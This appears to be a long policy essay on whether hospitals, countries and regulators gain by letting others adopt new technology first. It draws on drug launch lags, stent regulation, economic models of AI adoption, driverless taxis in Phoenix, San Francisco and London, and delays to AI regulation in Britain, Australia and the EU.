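More than eight in ten US hospitals used AI in 2025, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, so most can no longer choose to wait before adopting any AI. About 69 percent used predictive AI, such as sepsis alerts, and 77 percent used generative AI, often to draft notes from a doctor's conversation with a patient.

Generative AI spread too quickly for anyone to learn much from published studies. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5 percent of hospitals used it within their records systems in 2024, and another 24.7 percent planned to do so within a year. Independent studies of each version of Epic's sepsis model took about three years to appear, much longer than the hospitals in the second group planned to wait.

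Hospitals that can't wait for studies can test the tools themselves, and many report doing so. In a US government survey report, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found that 82 percent of hospitals with predictive AI had checked at least some of their models for accuracy in 2024, 74 percent had checked for bias, and 79 percent had monitored or evaluated models after installing them. The shares that had done so for all or most of their models were lower, at 71, 57 and 58 percent respectively. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a check could be anything from a full study to a quick look at a few cases.

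Poorer and smaller hospitals are less likely to use predictive AI and less likely to test it. In the same survey, 37 percent of independent hospitals used it, compared with 86 percent of those in a hospital group, and 56 percent of rural hospitals did, compared with 81 percent of urban ones. Small, rural or independent hospitals that did use it were less likely to have tested it for accuracy or bias. Healthcare Dive reported similar results from a study of 2023 data, in which hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test.

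Some of the hospitals that held back from generative AI look like deliberate second movers. Everson and colleagues found that hospitals that tested their predictive models thoroughly were more likely to be planning to use generative AI within a year than to be using it already. These hospitals may have been waiting to see how others got on, or they may take longer to approve anything because they are thorough.

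Independent hospitals and those with many patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, were more likely to have no plans. A lack of resources is the more likely explanation. A hospital group can pay once to choose and test a tool for all its members, while an independent hospital must find the money and specialists by itself. The tools a hospital's records supplier offers also matter. In 2024, 90 percent of hospitals with the leading supplier used predictive AI, compared with 50 percent of the rest. The surveys show which hospitals were behind, but they don't establish the reasons.

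These hospitals depend most on what others have learned, yet they often differ from the large academic centres that publish the studies. The difference does not always hurt them. Among the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the second version of Epic's model scored highest at MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital that serves many poor patients, and lowest at Michigan. A hospital similar to MetroHealth that knew only Michigan's result might have rejected an alert that would have worked well for it. But MetroHealth had also tuned the model and had researchers on staff who could test it.

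## What drug approval shows about waiting

Medicines offer better evidence on waiting than hospital software does, because companies often launch the same drug in one country years before another. The launch lag is the time between a drug's first launch anywhere and its launch in a given country. During the lag, doctors elsewhere prescribe the drug and report problems, so researchers can check whether patients in the later country suffer less harm.

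### Why approved drugs still carry unknown risks

Before a company can sell a new drug in the US, it must give the FDA evidence from human trials that the drug is safe and works. The trials typically involve 600 to 3,000 people, according to *PDUFA and Initial U.S. Drug Launches* (Olson, 2009). That is usually enough people to show a benefit but too few to reveal a rare harm. The table gives the chance that at least one person in a group of people taking the drug suffers a side effect.

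| Frequency of the side effect | 600 people | 3,000 people | 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 45% | 95% | over 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6% | 26% | over 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.6% | 3% | 63% |

A single case seldom proves that a drug caused harm, since people who take no drug also have heart attacks and liver failure. Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, write that trials would not normally detect a reaction that affects as few as 1 patient in 1,000. Trials also study selected patients under controlled conditions, so they can miss dangerous interactions with other medicines.

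After a drug is approved, doctors may prescribe it to people unlike those in the trials. *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of cisapride, which the FDA approved for night-time reflux in adults. Many paediatricians gave it to infants with reflux, and 24 of those infants reportedly died. Nearly 20 million Americans took at least one of the five drugs that left the market for safety reasons between September 1997 and September 1998.

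### Whether patients in later countries come to less harm

Olson (2013), in *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, counted the adverse reactions reported in the first two years after approval for drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004. Among the 228 drugs launched abroad first, those with a longer record abroad had fewer reported reactions in the US than those that arrived soon after their foreign launch. Olson concludes that foreign experience provides information that helps protect US patients.

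More surprisingly, Olson also found that drugs launched first in the US had fewer serious reactions than drugs launched first abroad, even though the US had no foreign experience with the US-first drugs to learn from. The difference was about 40 percent on the usual interpretation of Olson's statistical model.

Both results can be true because they compare different drugs. Suppose drug A launches first in the US, drug B arrives from Europe after three months, and drug C arrives from Europe after four years. Olson's results imply that C will have fewer reported reactions than B because of its longer record there, and that A will also have fewer than B, for some other reason. Whether A has more or fewer than C depends on how large the two effects are.

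Olson suggests that the other reason may be quality, since a company might launch first in the US when its application is especially strong, and the data would not show this strength directly. Olson also found nearly the same reduction among novel drugs as among less novel ones. This counts against another possible explanation, that companies launch minor variations on existing drugs in the US first and that these are safer because doctors already know the type.

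Selection also makes it harder to say how waiting helps. If a drug causes serious harm abroad, its maker may never get it approved in the US, and Olson's data include only approved drugs. Those that arrive after four years have already been used abroad for four years without being ruled out. American patients benefit when a harmful drug never reaches the US, but that differs from learning to use a good drug more safely. Companies may also have brought some types of drug to the US later than others, for reasons that affect the drugs' safety.

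Moreover, Olson counted reports rather than injuries. The FDA particularly encourages doctors to report unexpected reactions. If a side effect is already on the label because it was seen abroad, American doctors may report it less often even if it harms just as many patients.

Grabowski and Wang used the same reporting system to study 293 drugs approved between 1992 and 2002, adjusting for sales, type of drug and typical patients. A drug that reached the US 12 months after its foreign launch had about 20 fewer serious reports a year than one launched first in the US, where the average was 60. Launching abroad first made no statistically significant difference by itself, so the reduction seems to depend on the length of the lag.

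Waiting for a longer regulatory review is different from waiting to see how patients abroad respond to a drug, and the evidence that waiting helps is more consistent in the second case. Grabowski and Wang found no reliable link between the length of the FDA's review and serious reactions after accounting for launch lag and other factors. An earlier study by Olson did find more reactions after faster reviews, as the US health research agency AHRQ reports in *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*.

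*Analysis of pharmaceutical safety-related regulatory actions in Japan* (Yamada, Kusama and colleagues, 2010) covers 135 drugs approved in Japan between 2000 and 2005. It counts the emergency safety notices and official safety instructions that the regulator issued within three years of approval. The regulator issued fewer of these for drugs with longer launch lags and for drugs that worked in a similar way to ones already on sale. The number of people in the clinical trials made no significant difference.

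Yamada and colleagues write that Japan may have been "free-riding" on safety data from other countries. They expected this benefit to shrink as companies moved towards launching drugs everywhere at once, and thought that whoever gets the first drug of a new type probably has to bear its risks. Their measure has a limitation similar to Olson's. A drug that arrives with a full list of warnings needs fewer new ones, so the result shows that fewer unexpected risks emerged, but not necessarily that there were fewer injuries.

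### When early use teaches nothing

A longer record helps only if someone collects the data. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) uses data from 2004 to 2013 on coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries. European rules required evidence that a stent was safe. The FDA also required evidence that it was effective, which often meant a large trial. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, compared with 11 in the US, and stents sold in both markets reached Europe ten months earlier.

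European doctors seem to have learned about stents from the trials that companies ran to win US approval, though one might have expected American doctors to learn from Europe's early use. When a stent was in such a trial, European hospitals' use of it rose over time and became steadier, which is consistent with doctors becoming surer of its quality. Neither happened with stents that were not in US trials. Grennan and Town estimate that doctors learned practically nothing from everyday use in Europe, because nobody systematically recorded which patients received which stent and how they fared.

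European patients therefore took the risk of going first without producing much knowledge. Grennan and Town estimate that the EU could have increased the total benefit to patients, hospitals and manufacturers by 5 to 8 percent if it had required more testing before sale. In the extreme case where everyday use produced as much knowledge as a trial at no extra cost, the gain would have been 19 percent. These estimates depend on the economic model used to infer what doctors knew from what they bought. The same problem could easily arise if hundreds of hospitals used an AI tool without comparing outcomes.

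### Public Citizen's seven-year rule

The consumer group Public Citizen tells American patients to be deliberate second movers. In 1999, its Health Research Group decided to advise patients to wait until five years after approval before taking a new prescription drug, unless it was a breakthrough. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *New Research Results on Safety of Newly Approved Drugs* (2002) announced that the group was extending the wait to seven years because of the study by Lasser and colleagues. The group's director, Sidney Wolfe, co-wrote the study.

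Lasser and colleagues checked whether 548 drugs approved between 1975 and 1999 were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a new black box warning, the strongest warning the FDA can require on a drug's label. This happened to 56 of them, or 10.2 percent. Many of the drugs had been on sale for only a few years, so the researchers also estimated the risk over 25 years and put it at 20 percent.

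Half of these safety actions, and 94 percent of the 16 withdrawals, came within seven years of a drug's introduction. Public Citizen gives both figures as the reason for its rule.

The figures support waiting, but not specifically for seven years. Half of the safety actions came later than that. Half of the withdrawals came within two years, so a much shorter wait would have avoided many of the worst drugs. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, a worldwide review, would suggest a longer wait, since it found a median of ten years between launch and first withdrawal for drugs introduced after 1960. The overall risk may also have grown. U.S. Pharmacist's *What's Safer* (2014) describes a later study in which newer drugs had a one in three chance of a black box warning or a safety withdrawal within 25 years.

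The rule is much easier to defend because it exempts breakthroughs, meaning drugs with a documented advantage over older, proven ones. Patients lose little by waiting for a drug that is no better than an existing one, but they could lose a great deal if they have no good alternative. Doctors can often tell on the day of approval whether a drug qualifies for the exception, because trials are better at measuring benefits than rare harms. Lasser and colleagues similarly advise doctors to avoid new drugs when an older one works about as well.

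The rule would stop working for the drugs it covers if everyone followed it. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 patients. If a million people take it during its first seven years, about 100 will have liver failure, and doctors have a good chance of noticing the pattern. If everyone waits, there will be no cases, and doctors will know no more about this risk in the eighth year than they did when the drug was approved. As with AI devices, time since approval is only a rough substitute for a record of use.

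Companies would also lose seven years of sales while their patents ran down. Under the US law that Olson (2009) describes, a company can recover some of the patent life it loses to regulatory delay, but the extension can't take the total beyond 14 years. A seven-year wait would use up half of that. Companies would have less reason to develop drugs that offer no clear advantage, though Public Citizen might accept that. People would still use breakthrough drugs and generate reports about them, so some learning would continue even if everyone followed the rule.

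Public Citizen also blames part of the delay on a reluctant FDA and poor reporting. The diet drug sibutramine, for example, stayed on sale until 2010, although the group had petitioned for a ban in 2002. The FDA receives reports of fewer than one in ten adverse reactions. Better reporting would reveal a drug's faults sooner without exposing more patients, so cautious patients would not have to wait as long.

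### What patients lose by waiting

Economists and doctors have argued since the 1970s about the harm done by delaying new drugs. Most of the argument has been about a 1962 US law passed after the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the US. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, recounts that an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, blocked its sale in the US because she considered the tests inadequate. Doctors had still given it to about 20,000 Americans as an experimental drug, and ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken it. The 1962 law required companies to prove that new drugs worked and gave the FDA more control over trials.

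In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the law had cost patients more than it had saved them. According to Econlib, Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell from an average of 43 a year in the decade before the law to 16 a year in the decade after. Seidman summarises the resulting estimates:

| Effect of the 1962 law | Estimated value per year |
|---|---|
| Less money spent on ineffective drugs | gain of $100 million |
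| Fewer new drugs and less information about them | loss of $300–400 million |
| Less competition and higher prices | loss of $50 million |

Peltzman estimated the law's net loss at between $250 million and $350 million a year. To estimate how much money ineffective drugs had wasted, he compared demand for new drugs just after launch with demand four years later. If doctors had been believing exaggerated claims, demand should have dropped as they learned how well the drugs worked. It hardly did, so Peltzman concluded that the law had little waste to prevent.

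The FDA and its allies in the Senate attacked these estimates at hearings in 1973. They pointed out that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962 and argued that the number of important drugs had stayed about the same. Peltzman had allowed for the earlier trend, and replied that the FDA's choice of important drugs was highly subjective. Senator Gaylord Nelson objected that sales don't show a drug's medical worth, because doctors often prescribe badly. This objection is serious because Peltzman's method relies on doctors eventually recognising a useless drug.

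Even if the estimates are right, they measure the harm done by the law, not the harm of waiting to learn. Much of the loss Peltzman estimated comes from drugs that companies never developed, so no country could use them. A two-year delay deprives only the patients who needed the drug during those two years.

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, came closer to measuring the harm done by waiting when he compared the drugs available in Britain and the US between 1962 and 1971. Britain had gained many useful drugs earlier, and Wardell judged that the harm from additional side effects had been small. He concluded that the US had lost more than it had gained from its caution. The gap lasted for years, and Olson (2009) cites research showing that Britain introduced new drugs an average of 27.7 months before the US.

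The FDA told the Senate that Americans were not missing any significant drug known to be safe and effective. As Seidman observes, this was close to true by definition, because the FDA considered a drug safe and effective only if the evidence would justify approving it. Critics of the lag pointed to practolol, a heart drug available in Britain but not in the US, which some patients with asthma could tolerate better than the American alternative. In the mid-1970s, however, its maker withdrew it from general use because it had damaged some patients' eyes and scarred their abdominal organs. American patients had missed the drug's benefits but also escaped those injuries, and this one case can't show which country did better overall.

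Officials have stronger reasons to avoid approving a bad drug than to avoid delaying a good one. People harmed by a bad drug can be identified and can testify, but when a patient dies because a good drug was delayed, the family usually doesn't know that earlier approval would have prevented the death. FDA Commissioner Schmidt complained that Congress had never held a hearing on the agency's failure to approve a new drug. A hospital executive who postpones a useful AI alert is in much the same position, so the absence of complaints is poor evidence that waiting was harmless.

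### Why some countries get drugs late

A country can get a drug late without having chosen to wait. Papanicolas and colleagues (2026), in *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays*, tracked 241 drugs that the FDA or the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had approved between 2014 and 2018. They measured how long companies took to submit each drug to five regulators and how long each regulator took to review it.

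Median review times ranged from 9.2 months in Japan to 14.1 at the EMA, while median submission delays ranged from zero at the FDA to 18.5 months in Australia. The Australian delay is less certain than the other figures, because submission dates were missing for 47 percent of the drugs approved there. Companies submitted 70 percent of the drugs to the FDA first and none to Australia first. By the end of 2022, they had submitted only 49 percent to Japan.

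Companies submitted drugs with moderate or high medical value about six months earlier, on average, than drugs with low value. *Timing is everything* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) suggests that companies take low-value drugs to the US first because governments elsewhere bargain harder over prices. Drugs with clear benefits tend to reach most rich countries at about the same time. Much of the present lag therefore harms patients less than a count of missing drugs would suggest.

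Poorer countries wait much longer for new drugs. Cockburn and Schankerman, writing in the World Economic Forum's *How to get new drugs launched faster*, examined 642 drugs in 76 countries. A quarter of new drugs became available within two years in high-income countries, but reaching the same share took nine years in low-income ones. The researchers estimate that price regulation lengthens launch lags by about 25 percent, and that long product patents shorten them by 37 percent compared with having none. The cholesterol drug lovastatin reached Egypt 12 years after the FDA approved it. Doctors elsewhere had long since learned most of what they could from its early use.

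Patients in a country where drugs launch late can benefit from foreign experience whether or not their government meant to wait. But the lag alone doesn't show that the country is a deliberate second mover, just as a hospital's late start with AI doesn't show that it was watching other hospitals. A country in this position also can't end its wait just by reviewing drugs faster.

### How regulators learn

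Regulators also have to learn how to assess a new kind of product, and the first company to apply pays for some of that learning. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), a study of US medical devices, Ariel Dora Stern found that the first product of its kind spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in the approval process than later ones. By a rough calculation, a delay that long costs at least 7 percent of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Earlier studies of drugs had instead found regulatory advantages for early movers.

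Technological novelty explained little of the difference. Publishing objective guidelines on the evidence the FDA wanted shortened approval, by about 40 percent according to an earlier version of the study presented in 2014. Before such guidelines exist, the pioneer and the regulator have to work out the right tests together, and later applicants can copy them. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers, probably because they were less able to withstand the delay. A regulator that publishes its requirements early can therefore reduce one disadvantage of going first without paying anyone.

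Regulators can also learn from one another through regulatory reliance, in which one regulator uses another's assessment instead of doing its own full review. At an Institute of Medicine workshop on international drug rules, Peter Honig of AstraZeneca described World Health Organization programmes that help governments with few specialists check that imported medicines are safe and effective. Those governments can then concentrate on local problems, such as protecting the supply chain, instead of reproducing a richer country's whole system.

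Regulators can also share information but make their own assessments, as those of Australia, Canada and other countries do for new cancer drugs in Project Orbis, according to Papanicolas and colleagues. This takes more resources than reliance, but regulators are less likely to repeat one another's mistakes.

Independent regulators may reach different conclusions from the same evidence. The FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer but later revoked the approval because the drug had not lengthened patients' lives or improved their quality of life and had increased the risk of serious side effects. Other countries kept it approved. In 2002, Worst Pills, Best Pills complained that two drugs removed in other countries because of liver damage were still on sale in the US. A regulator that relies on another's approval also has to decide whether to follow when the other reverses it.

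Reliance speeds up access, but it can reduce the benefit of waiting. The first regulator's assessment rests mostly on trials, so a country that immediately adopts it learns nothing about the rare effects that appear only in wide use. A country that approves the same drug two years later can use both the assessment and two years of reports from the drug's use. Reliance also can't make companies apply sooner, and late applications account for most of the lag in countries such as Australia.

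### How AI deployment differs from medicine

Drug makers must test their products on people before they sell them, but no general rule of this kind covers AI. Hospitals could switch on Epic's first sepsis model without anyone running a trial on patients, and even the FDA's main route for AI medical devices doesn't require new tests on people. The first hospitals to deploy an AI tool may therefore be doing testing that a drug company would have finished before launch. A hospital that waits for their results could learn more than a country that waits while others use a newly approved drug, because the hospital starts out knowing less. But the early hospitals' patients may also face larger risks than the first patients to receive an approved drug.

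Monitoring is compulsory for drug companies. In the US, they have 15 days to report reactions that are both serious and unexpected, but they don't always comply. Psychiatric News' *1 in 10 Serious or Unexpected Adverse Drug Events Not Reported* describes a study in which 13 percent of reports of patient deaths were late. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare also re-examines new active drugs, in principle eight years after approval. Reporting by doctors is mostly voluntary in the US, but the US system still gave Olson and others enough data to compare hundreds of drugs.

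Most AI deployment has nothing comparable. Makers of AI medical devices have reporting duties, but many of the writing assistants and scheduling tools that hospitals use don't count as devices. Hospitals that find a fault in such a tool can usually keep it to themselves. Without a shared record, early use of AI may resemble Europe's experience with stents more than Japan's with late drugs.

Patents give drug developers a reason to go first. A patent holder can keep direct copies off the market for years, and US and EU law restore some of the patent time that companies lose before approval. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* explains that the EU does not do this for medical devices, which would include AI products sold as devices. Going first also helps drug companies gain market share. Yan, in a dissertation at Emory University, found that the first drug of its kind had a market share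 about 23 percentage points higher than its followers' during its first five years, though followers that arrived within two years reduced this advantage.

AI developers can also obtain patents and keep their methods secret, but these protections cover the product, not what its users learn. A hospital that discovers why an alert gives too many false alarms normally has no exclusive right to that knowledge and earns nothing when other hospitals use it. Similarly, drug patents reward the company that developed the drug, not the patients who took it first. Giving deployers exclusive rights to what they learn could reward them, but it could also keep other hospitals from using that knowledge.

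Finally, a drug usually stays the same, so most of what American doctors have learned about a tablet still applies when it reaches Japan four years after the US. Even so, Honig told the Institute of Medicine workshop that China, Korea and Taiwan require tests on their own populations before they approve a new drug. AI tools vary much more, between hospitals and between versions. After a seven-year wait, the version that the first deployers tested would probably have been replaced.

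## When states let other states go first

A government that delays allowing an AI system on its roads or in its hospitals can learn from countries that allowed it earlier. But two economic models give opposite results on whether the world as a whole learns anything while governments wait.

### Learning from time or from use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have switched can't go back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology is by then. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none will come. A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster.

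Their numerical example starts with a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology can't give it up. Twenty years without a disaster reduce the 20 percent chance to about 8 percent, and forty years reduce it to about 3 percent. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, the best plan has about 3 percent of sectors using the new one after 20 years, 29 percent after 30, and all of them after about 40. If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth justifies slower adoption because the possible damage grows too, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far ahead.

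The dates are only illustrative. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20 percent by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk. The more important assumption is that evidence of harm arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before the technology is widely used. They also accept that early adoption might help people learn, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first.

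Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people learn about harm only by using AI. A planner chooses how much AI to adopt in each of two periods, from none to full adoption. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period, but if AI is harmful it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner's initial probability that AI is harmful is μ. If AI is harmful, the chance that the harm is discovered in period 1 equals the share of AI adopted in that period.

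Suppose b = 1, d = 4 and the planner values period 2 at δ = 0.9 times period 1. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if b − μd is positive, so μ must be below b/d, or 0.25.

If the planner can learn from use and reverse adoption, it accepts more risk. Full adoption in period 1 reveals whether AI is harmful, and the planner continues only if it isn't. The expected payoff is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

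which is positive if

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb) = 1.9 / 4.9 = 0.39.

When μ is between 0.25 and 0.39, the planner expects a loss in period 1 but accepts it for what it will learn. Gans's 2024 manuscript has d − δb in the denominator, which would raise the upper limit to 0.61. The minus sign doesn't follow from the manuscript's own payoff, which at μ = 0.5 is 1 − 2 + 0.45 = −0.55.

If the planner can't reverse adoption, it has to live with any harm in period 2 as well. For a planner that adopts a share x in period 1 and the rest in period 2 if no harm has appeared, the expected payoff is

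(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The last term is the value of learning from the part adopted while the rest is still uncommitted. It disappears when x is 1, because nothing is then left to hold back. Full adoption is best only if

μ < b / [d + δ(d − b)] = 1 / 6.7 = 0.15.

Above that, the planner should adopt only partially, and above about 0.29 it should adopt nothing. The table shows the best share to adopt in period 1, calculated from these payoffs.

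| Probability that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 0.27 | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 0.35 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gans uses the same framework to explain why Acemoglu and Lensman recommend delay. Suppose adoption is irreversible, μ is 0.20, and a laboratory has a 50 percent chance of detecting any harm in period 1 whether or not anyone uses AI. The planner should then adopt nothing in period 1, rather than the 69 percent it should adopt when it can learn only from use. If adoption is reversible, the laboratory's work gives the planner no reason to delay.

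The two models therefore disagree mainly about which harms people can find without deployment. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without deployment. Acemoglu and Lensman also mention education, but as a case where schools might be unable to give up chatbots after learning that the chatbots harm students. If both are right, schools have to use chatbots to learn about the harm but can't easily stop afterwards, so a partial trial makes most sense there.

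Another open question is how much a small trial reveals. In Gans's model, adopting 1 percent gives only a 1 percent chance of discovering the harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) assumes nearly the opposite in its main model, where a test on a few people is as informative as a full release. The 2026 version recommends that regulators first choose between immediate release and a limited trial, and after a trial decide whether to release or withdraw the system. Such a trial would mainly catch common faults.

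In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning. Some side effects appear only after a technology has been in wide use for long enough, so neither a long wait nor a quick, large release would reveal them. They recommend that the regulator cap the technology's scale and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. Of the policies they consider, this gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the developer has learned or how little the developer cares about harm to others. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the policy halfway.

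### Why each state would rather follow

Gans considers only one planner, but the model can be extended to several states of equal size, each deciding for itself.

Suppose adoption is reversible and one state adopts fully in period 1. Any state that waits learns whether AI is harmful and can expect δ(1 − μ)b in period 2. If it also adopts in period 1, its payoff changes by b − μd. That change is negative when μ is above 0.25, so in that case the state should wait.

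When μ is between 0.25 and 0.39, each state would go first if it were alone but prefers that another begin. At μ = 0.30, for example, the first state's expected payoff is 0.43 and each follower's is 0.63, while every state gets nothing if nobody starts. Under the formula used for hospitals in a waiting game, the chance that nobody starts is then 10 percent with two states and 28 percent with ten. At μ = 0.35, these chances rise to 47 and 66 percent.

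When μ is above 0.39, no state would start a trial for its own benefit. Two states together would still gain from a trial in one of them until μ reached 0.48, and ten states would until it reached 0.77. If states can't reverse adoption, they have even more reason to wait, and a state that can learn from another's full adoption should wait whenever μ is above 0.15.

Both models can therefore be right. A state that watches others learns about AI's harms over time whatever it does itself, much as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, but states as a group can learn about them only from someone's use of AI, as Gans assumes. A single country can safely follow the advice to go slowly as long as others keep deploying AI.

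The extension assumes that foreign results apply fully at home and that all states face the same benefits and risks. As with hospitals, a state that learns less from others has less reason to wait, and one with more to gain may start without waiting.

### Driverless cars from Arizona to London

Some US states competed to go first with driverless cars. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company had no testing permit. Uber moved them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and that Arizona had not supervised the tests adequately.

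Alphabet's Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. San Francisco had a worse experience with General Motors' Cruise. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. A state can thus reverse this kind of adoption quickly, at least before taxi drivers have left the trade.

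Cities that waited now have far more evidence. According to Popa (2026), in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*, Waymo has completed more than 20 million trips. Waymo reports 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers over the same distance. Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas got the service in the first half of September 2026. They benefit from years of corrections to Waymo's software without having to study what went wrong in Phoenix.

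Britain came later, but hardly by choice. In 2017, its finance minister, Philip Hammond, wanted fully driverless cars on the roads by 2021, and in 2025 the government moved its planned pilot services forward from 2027 to 2026. A permit scheme for services without a driver opened on May 15, 2026. Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on September 3, but they used older rules, as Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. Those rules require a licensed driver who stays ready to take over.

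Waymo had also planned to start selling rides in London that September. A driverless service there needs a safety listing for the vehicle, a national permit and the consent of Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. By late August, no company had any of the three. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, blames infighting at TfL, technical problems and a power struggle in City Hall, none of which involved deliberately waiting to learn from San Francisco.

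Londoners have still learned something from the delay. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), published in October, draws on evidence from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless taxis arrived. Tumlin questioned the operators' safety claims, and the committee also heard about hesitant vehicles and poor interactions with emergency services. It wants Transport for London (TfL) to require clear plans for sharing data, protecting passengers, serving disabled people and working with emergency crews. TfL had not yet published its guidance, so these lessons were not yet part of the rules.

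British law may reflect a lesson from the earlier Tempe crash. The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, discussed the crash in their work. The Act makes it a crime for a company to withhold or misstate certain safety information about its vehicles. Britain was able to write this rule before any driverless taxi carried a paying passenger there.

London would also be a first deployer in some respects. The London Assembly Transport Committee doubts that safety results from US cities will carry over to London's complex road network, and it knew of no fully driverless passenger service in Europe. Wayve's supervised trial, which the committee says covers up to 15 vehicles for a year, is a sensible response because it lets London collect evidence from its own streets while someone is ready to brake. Because a driver is always present, the trial can't show how passengers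 would cope in an emergency without one.

London is also looking at Norway. Jaffer (2026), in *Norway offers lessons for London on self driving taxis*, reports that a former TfL director recommended the approach of Oslo, where the public transport agency has tested self-driving vehicles as part of its own network. In December, the London Assembly's *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* (2026) called for research into a similar model led by public transport. A city that adopts a technology late can learn from others what to use it for, as well as whether it is safe.

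### Foreign approvals for AI medical devices

Britain's plans for medical devices are a more deliberate attempt to rely on other countries' regulators. In May 2024, the UK medicines and devices regulator (MHRA) proposed to let manufacturers sell certain devices in Britain based on approval in Australia, Canada, the EU or the US. In July 2025, after a public consultation, it said it would go ahead with a reliance route. Britain already accepts many devices approved under EU rules, under temporary arrangements that end in 2028 or 2030.

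The MHRA's 2024 proposal left out AI software that another regulator had cleared because it was similar to an earlier product, which is the FDA's main route for AI devices. The exclusion is good evidence that the MHRA had learned how the FDA makes decisions, but it is not much evidence of how the devices performed in American hospitals.

As with medicines, a country that accepts an FDA decision straight away can learn from American patients only if it keeps checking their results afterwards. Updates make reliance harder, because the relying regulator has to know whether the approval still covers a device that its manufacturer has since retrained. In October 2023, the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA published joint principles for plans that set out in advance which changes a manufacturer may make and how it will test them. Britain helped write these principles, so here it was working alongside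 the US and Canada rather than following them.

The MHRA also runs a trial scheme, AI Airlock, in which it works with manufacturers and the health service on a few devices that are hard to regulate. This resembles the limited trials that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. Britain can use the scheme to investigate questions that foreign approvals don't answer, such as how well a device works with the health service's records.

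### Waiting to regulate

When a government postpones AI rules, companies usually keep deploying AI, so the country's own residents may be among the first people exposed while officials wait to see how another country's law turns out. Britain did the opposite with driverless taxis in London, passing a law before any such service began.

In October 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, said Britain would not rush to regulate AI because it couldn't write sensible laws about something it didn't yet fully understand. In the meantime, the government set up an institute to test advanced models, which comes close to what Gans calls lab learning. The next government promised in July 2024 to put binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but in February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. By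 then, learning no longer seems to have been the main reason for waiting.

Australia also changed course. In September 2024, its government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, similar in design to the EU's. In August 2025, the country's Productivity Commission advised the government to pause them until it had checked existing law for gaps, and that December the government chose in its national AI plan to rely mainly on existing laws. The change seems to have owed more to concern about the cost of regulation than to any evidence of how the EU's rules had worked.

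Governments waiting to learn from the EU AI Act have had little evidence to go on. The Act became law in 2024, but its bans took effect only in February 2025 and its duties for developers of general-purpose models in August 2025. The main duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to postpone them until as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Even on the original timetable, those duties would have applied for only four months by December 2026. Other governments can already learn from the Act not to set deadlines before the standards exist, but it is too early to tell whether the duties prevent harm.

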